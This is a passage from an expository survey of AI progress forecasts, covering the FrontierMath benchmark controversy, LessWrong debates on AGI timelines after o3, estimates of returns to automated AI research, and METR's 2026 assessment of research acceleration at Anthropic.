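Chollet had also proposed that AGI would be here when nobody could any longer write tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on a third version, ARC-AGI-3. By Chollet's test, whether AGI has arrived now depends on whether anyone can write a fourth version that is still easy for people and hard for AI.

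### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, written by mathematicians for Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. Earlier models had solved about 2% of them, and OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2%. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had expected models to reach that score about a year later.

Many people thought every FrontierMath problem was at the research frontier, partly because famous mathematicians, including Terence Tao, had said how hard the problems were. Tao had seen only the hardest tier. About 25% of the problems were at the level of an olympiad or a strong undergraduate, 50% needed graduate training and 25% resembled early research. Since o3 scored almost exactly 25%, several LessWrong readers guessed that it had solved only the easy ones. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that it had solved problems in all three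 tiers, though it probably still struggled with the hardest.

The score also took a lot of computing power. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Mark Chen of OpenAI, who attributed the score to "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's chart had a second, darker bar at roughly 7% or 8%, which readers took to be the score with ordinary settings. One mathematician on LessWrong assumed that each problem had cost as much as an ARC puzzle in the expensive run. He calculated a cost of about $14,500 per correct answer and said he would happily have done the work at that rate.

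In January 2025, a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding, which most of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the funding, which it got only shortly before the o3 announcement. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate but, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

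When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April, it scored about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more test-time compute or a different selection of problems (180, against 290 in Epoch AI's test). The model had also changed, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

Better evidence on that point came from a later model. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do worse on problems whose solutions it didn't have. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, a newer and harder set, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is reassuring about GPT-5.4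 Pro, but only indirectly about o3.

The benchmark also contained errors, which led Epoch AI to correct or remove 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Mistakes in an answer key usually cause right answers to be marked wrong, so the early scores were probably a little too low.

FrontierMath has since stopped being useful for telling the best models apart. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models could solve less than 70% of its problems in October 2025. Eleven months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open conjectures instead of problems with known answers, and a model must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%) on a budget of $300 per problem. The LessWrong mathematician had guessed that o3 spent more than ten times as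 much on each of the original FrontierMath problems.

### What readers concluded about timelines

A commenter in *o3*, LessWrong's main thread on the announcement, asked how people's AGI timelines had changed. The answers there and elsewhere depended less on o3's scores than on what people thought had produced them.

Some people thought the speed of progress mattered most. Jason Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, contrasted the three months between the announcements of o1 and o3 with the one or two years between pretrained models. One reader called the pace "absolutely alarming" and hoped his own short timelines would turn out to be wrong. But OpenAI announced the two models at different stages of development. Rumours of an o1 prototype went back to November 2023, and OpenAI had held the model back for safety testing and to make it cheap enough to sell. It announced o3 before finishing either step.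 The releases were seven months apart, from o1-preview in September to o3 in April 2025, which is still quick but much less alarming than three months.

A related argument didn't depend on the three-month figure. OpenAI seemed to have a training process that improved a model on almost any task with checkable answers, and one commenter saw no clear reason for the improvement to stop at human level. Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong writer on computing power, replied that the supply of checkable problems might limit it. Others doubted that the gains would carry over to work that can't be checked automatically, since o1's gains mostly hadn't. The mathematics results of 2026 bear out the prediction about checkable tasks but don't settle how much carries over to other work.

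Thane Ruthenis, who had argued in November that progress looked stuck, said o3 hadn't changed his timelines. He had expected something like it since the rumours of November 2023. A critic objected that a rumour is not a demonstration, and asked for a public forecast to check. Ruthenis had only a private message from 1 December 2023, and conceded that nobody else should give him credit for it. His logic was still fine, because someone who is already 95% sure of an outcome learns little when it happens.

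Nesov's own update was about funding. He thought o3 had made training systems costing $100 billion to $200 billion likely, compared with perhaps $1.5 billion to $5 billion for the system behind o3. Without such a success, investors might have stopped at about $30 billion, and progress might have slowed for years while the labs looked for a reason to spend more. He wrote that timelines had moved up by a few years in the scenarios where this slowdown would have happened. He wasn't sure how likely those scenarios had been, so the effect on his overall median is unclear. The argument supports the least certain part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, the $100 billion cluster, without assuming that o3 was close to AGI.

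Readers with longer timelines mostly worried about reliability. One of them argued that AI can replace a worker only if it very rarely breaks down, and that optimists had repeatedly underestimated this. Even rare errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, so it needs to notice and repair its own errors. He thought AI research might be an exception, so he expected AI to have little effect on most jobs for some time and then a sudden, large one.

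Commenters also disagreed about whether test-time compute, the computation a model uses to think about a question, could keep growing. A lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, but it pays for thinking again with each question. One commenter concluded that test-time compute would never grow as far as training compute had. Another replied that labs can train the next model on the expensive answers, which turns much of the thinking into a one-time cost as well.

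### Jurkovic's three-year timeline

Two days after the announcement, Nikola Jurkovic posted *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. His median date for AGI was the end of 2027, and o3 had barely moved it. He wrote the post to help people plan around that date, not to argue for it, and drew on workshops he had run for about 50 people.

Jurkovic defines AGI as a system that can perform 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022, which is close to the definition used here. He thought the exact wording mattered little, because once AI automates AI research it should soon meet every definition. His story runs as follows:

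| By the end of | What Jurkovic expected |
|---|---|
| 2025 | AI assistants competently do most real software tasks that take a person two hours |
| 2026 | Agents do coding tasks that take several days, and the US government puts the leading companies under control bordering on nationalisation |
| 2027 | AI agents make up most of the companies' effective workforce, and AGI arrives |
| 2028 | People can no longer contribute to the technical research |

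He therefore advised people to skip preparatory jobs, try to do the important work now, and favour the few places with influence over the outcome. He thought outside researchers should weight a project's value by the chance that a leading lab would ever use the results. He also put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at about 15%, mostly because of the tensions he expected AGI to cause.

Jurkovic predicted that in mid-2025 AI would score about 85% on SWE-bench and 1.1 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. A score of 1.1 would beat about 70% of human experts given eight hours. He later judged his 2025 forecasts "pretty calibrated", though they were slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a test of using a computer, and too high on FrontierMath and public attention to AI. The wider group of forecasters did about as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict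 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecast was about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, close on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

The benchmark forecasts were roughly right, but on 12 February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median two years later, to the end of 2029, because higher scores had done less to speed up AI research and adoption than he expected. He had warned in the original post that hitting the predicted scores wouldn't be strong evidence for a three-year timeline, because benchmarks were so loosely connected to real work.

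On 17 November 2026 he moved it again, to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. His main reason was METR's report on AI research at Anthropic (covered in the next section). Returning to the original date doesn't make the original forecast right. Neither AGI nor the government control he expected by late 2026 has arrived. But he now has evidence about the step from benchmarks to research, which he could only assume in 2024.

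Jurkovic's forecast for what comes after AGI was more cautious than his title suggests. When a commenter proposed a $10,000 bet on superintelligence, he gave a median of about mid-2029, largely because a treaty, a pause, sabotage or a war might slow progress. He declined the bet because he wasn't sure that, if he won, either of them would be alive or money would still be worth anything.

### Sotala's request for a model

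On 23 December, Kaj Sotala, another longtime LessWrong writer, complained that people kept announcing timelines of five years or less without explaining them. They usually said only that they had thought about it a lot, that people at the AI companies seemed to believe it, or that it felt right given recent progress. Most of the comments on o3 gave the last reason. He found Aschenbrenner's passages on the data wall and unhobbling somewhat convincing, but thought they only listed more things that labs could try. He wanted someone to go through the limitations of current models and explain how each would be overcome.

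Sotala pointed out that most AI researchers disagreed with LessWrong. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. Their median estimate for a 50% chance of AGI was 23 or 92 years away, depending on the wording. At a 2024 workshop on how far away AGI was, 16.6% of 138 researchers chose five years or less, and 37% chose more than 20.

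These surveys are better evidence that short timelines were unusual than that they were wrong. The forecast was 23 years when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 92 years when it was about automating every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, a researcher with a worked-out forecast should give similar answers to both. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no more of a model than the people Sotala was criticising. In reply to Sotala, the forecaster Eli Lifland did offer a model, which starts from RE-Bench and estimates the time from there to AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

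## Whether automated AI research would speed up AI progress (June 2024 to November 2026)

Lifland's model, like Aschenbrenner's forecast, depends on AI that can do AI research, because that would let AI improve itself. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner gave numerical estimates for such an explosion.

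### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner argued that labs could start an intelligence explosion by automating only one job, AI research. AI researchers read papers, think of experiments, code them and interpret the results, all on a computer, so an AI doing this work would need no robots or laboratories. He expected that by 2027 there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, assuming the best models cost roughly as much per token as they did in 2024. A leading lab had a few hundred researchers when he wrote.

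Those people had been improving algorithms by about half an OOM a year, so a decade of their work comes to 5 OOMs. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could plausibly do that in one year. He claimed only a tenfold speed-up from about a million times more research effort, so the argument would hold even if the 100 million figure were far off.

Aschenbrenner thought the most important obstacle was computing power for experiments. Labs test ideas by training models, and a million times more researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. But he argued that they could test ideas on small models, predict many results without running the experiment, and put months of thought into checking each experiment before starting it. Colleagues at the labs told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by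 a factor of 3 to 10. This is his most concrete evidence, but it is informal and describes a one-time gain.

Aschenbrenner found his friend James Bradbury's version of the objection especially compelling. Universities have tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers who contribute little to the best models, which Bradbury attributed to a lack of compute. Aschenbrenner answered that many of them work on the wrong problems and that none of them know the labs' unpublished methods. He also cited a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI without making much faster progress. Even if all of this is true, it shows only that compute isn't the whole explanation.

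Another obstacle is work that AI can't yet do. If AI does 90% of a researcher's job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes at most 10 times as fast. At 70%, the limit is 3.3 times. Aschenbrenner accepted this and expected it to delay the explosion by a couple of years at most. In his slower scenario, AI makes work 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026/27, more than 3 times as fast in 2027/28 and more than 10 times as fast in 2028/29.

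Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ones first. Aschenbrenner agreed, but thought a millionfold increase in effort was far more than the labs needed to maintain the old pace. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Returns to research

Forecasters use a number called r to estimate whether automated research would speed up AI progress. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software here means everything except the chips, and its efficiency has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI work.

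Suppose people have put 100 years of work into AI software, and AI then takes over the research on a fixed set of chips. If r is 2, each doubling of software requires total effort to rise by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41. The first doubling therefore takes 41 years of work (from 100 to 141) and the second takes 59 (from 141 to 200). The second takes 1.41 times as much work as the first, but by then the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so it takes 1.41/2 = 0.71 times as long.

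If r is 0.5, each doubling requires four times the total effort. The first takes 300 years of work and the second takes 1,200. Twice as many researchers with four times as much work need twice as long. In general:

time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a month, the next few go like this:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
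| 0.5 | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2 | 1 month | 0.71 months | 0.5 months | 0.35 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. For r = 2, the formula gives infinitely good software after about three and a half months, so physical limits must end the acceleration at some point. Progress can still start fast if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

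Aschenbrenner's rough figures imply that r is 2. Half an OOM a year makes a 100-fold improvement in four years, and he guessed that the relevant staff at a leading lab had grown perhaps tenfold. On these figures, software improved by two OOMs while research effort grew by one.

This calculation attributes all of the progress to the staff, although the labs' compute for experiments also grew. Suppose that compute grew 100-fold over the same four years, and that research input equals labour^0.6 × compute^0.4. Total input then grew by 10^0.6 × 100^0.4, or about 25-fold, which makes r about 1.4 for labour and compute together. If the chips are fixed, only labour keeps growing. Since labour has 60% of the weight, the relevant r is 0.6 × 1.4, or about 0.86, and progress slows down on these assumptions. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments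 need, which helps as long as small experiments remain informative.

### Is r above 1?

Epoch AI estimated r in several fields by comparing software improvements with the number of researchers. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. According to Forethought, the central estimates in other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and early work suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. Like Aschenbrenner's, these figures are probably too high if the supply of chips is fixed, because they count researchers but not compute.

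Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to account for compute in a LessWrong comment from around the start of 2025. He gave roughly even odds that a software-only explosion, one that adds more than about five years of algorithmic progress, was feasible. He estimated that algorithms were improving 3- to 4-fold a year, while the labs' hardware grew 4-fold and their effective research labour 1.6-fold. He also guessed, partly from poll answers, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower. The weight of 0.4 on compute in the calculation above comes from that guess.

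Greenblatt's central numbers favoured an explosion, but another commenter found a mistake in the method. The corrected r was 0.90 if algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year and 0.99 if they improved 4-fold. Greenblatt accepted the correction, but he also raised his probability to about 60% after an exchange with Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Davidson had argued that better algorithms make each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper, and that Greenblatt had given this too little weight. Davidson's own estimate started from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition:

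| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms also make AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Later training and tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware offers fresh easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson's estimate was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Leaving out either upward adjustment would bring it below 1, and both are largely guesswork, so the estimate only weakly supports an intelligence explosion.

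Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the same range in a simulation that begins when AI can fully automate AI research. It assumes that software progress initially becomes 2 to 32 times faster, that software can improve by another 6 to 16 OOMs before reaching its limits, that the chips stay fixed, and that nobody pauses for safety. It finds about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs would be about five years of overall progress, and the simulation's probability for his scenario is between about 20% and 60%.

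### Lifland's benchmarks and gaps

These estimates all assume AI that can already do the research. Lifland's reply to Sotala was about how long it would take to develop such AI.

METR published RE-Bench, a test with seven open-ended engineering problems from AI research, in November 2024. The problems include making code run faster on a GPU and using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. METR gave the same problems to AI agents and to 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per attempt, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried things much faster than people but gained less from extra time.

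Lifland called his argument "benchmarks + gaps". It goes like this:

1. Take as the endpoint AI that makes algorithmic progress five times as fast as it would be without any AI from after 2024. AI would get there if it could do nearly all research engineering and choose experiments as well as a median researcher at a leading company.
2. Extend the trend on RE-Bench. Lifland gave a 50% chance that AI would reach the top of the scale by the end of 2025.
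3. List what would still separate that AI from the endpoint. Real projects take longer, give less clear feedback and involve much more code, and the AI must also become much cheaper or faster than people.
4. Estimate how long those gaps will take to close, allowing for AI speeding up the work along the way. Lifland thought a few years was quite plausible, which gives the end of 2028.
5. Add up to about a year to get from there to AGI, if the endpoint doesn't already count.

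Lifland said the fourth step mattered most and that he was very uncertain about it, because there was little data on how fast such gaps close. The step-by-step argument is still much closer to what Sotala had asked for than most of the arguments about o3, because a reader can disagree with one step and work out how the conclusion changes.

One commenter thought the fourth step was biased because labs train their models to do well on whatever they can measure. Anything measurable becomes a benchmark and improves quickly, while anything else ends up on the list of gaps and improves slowly, so benchmark trends will make the gaps look easier to close than they are. The commenter (writing in 2025, since the reply mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet) said the model would beat them in a coding contest but couldn't do their job for even an hour without constant help. This is a good reason to expect longer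 timelines than Lifland's, but it includes no estimate of how much longer.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether research has a single speed. RE-Bench tests fairly straightforward engineering. If AGI needs a new paradigm, AI might automate the engineering without helping much to find the paradigm, and an AI able to invent the paradigm might not be possible until it has been found. His example was belief propagation, a method of reasoning about probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982. He doubted that fast computers and automated engineers would have produced it any sooner, because it needs so little calculation that people could have used it decades earlier.

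Radford Neal, a statistician, replied that Robert Gallager had published the method in 1962 as a way to correct errors in transmitted data. Neal noticed in 1996 that it was the same method. So Byrnes was right that a lack of computing power hadn't delayed the method, but automated research might still have sped it up, because an AI that had read every paper might have made the connection much sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked with Lifland, added that experts had repeatedly declared something impossible for language models shortly before the models did it. Lifland conceded that his forecasting method would be of little use if AGI did need a new paradigm and benchmark trends couldn't predict one.

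Two tests from October 2026 suggest that both critics were partly right. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the kind of work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a person's. The best models earned 65% of the marks on average, though they were near the top of many benchmarks.

The other test was closer to Byrnes's concern. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published one they hadn't seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human-designed method's gain. These models could not yet do this kind of research alone, though the test covered only one method and Lifland's date is still two years away.

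### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led Jurkovic to shorten his timeline again. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

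Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025.

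New training methods can also make progress faster without automation. Epoch AI found that, on several measures, reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR may have good grounds for its 80%, but outsiders can't check them, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors.

Still, the result surprised even people who had expected AI to speed up research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A doubling is at the top of Aschenbrenner's range for 2026/27.

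*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the rate of overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than two times. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, speeding up algorithms by 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that researchers must be sped up about 10 times, as if each had ten days for every calendar day.

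Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12 times, but this is not strong support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) concluded that the answers provided little information about the level of risk, partly because people are bad at estimating this kind of speed-up. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

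In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings strongly support the conclusion that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than people expected. He thinks they moderately support a second conclusion, that progress will then keep accelerating by itself, which requires r to be above 1. Readers had been treating the two conclusions as one.

For the second, Davidson looks at each link in the feedback loop. A given improvement in AI seems to have added much more research labour than he expected, which makes an explosion more likely. He learned less about whether extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But its compute was still growing, so this case can't be used to tell what would happen with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson finds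 it plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and he thinks an explosion "could still go either way".
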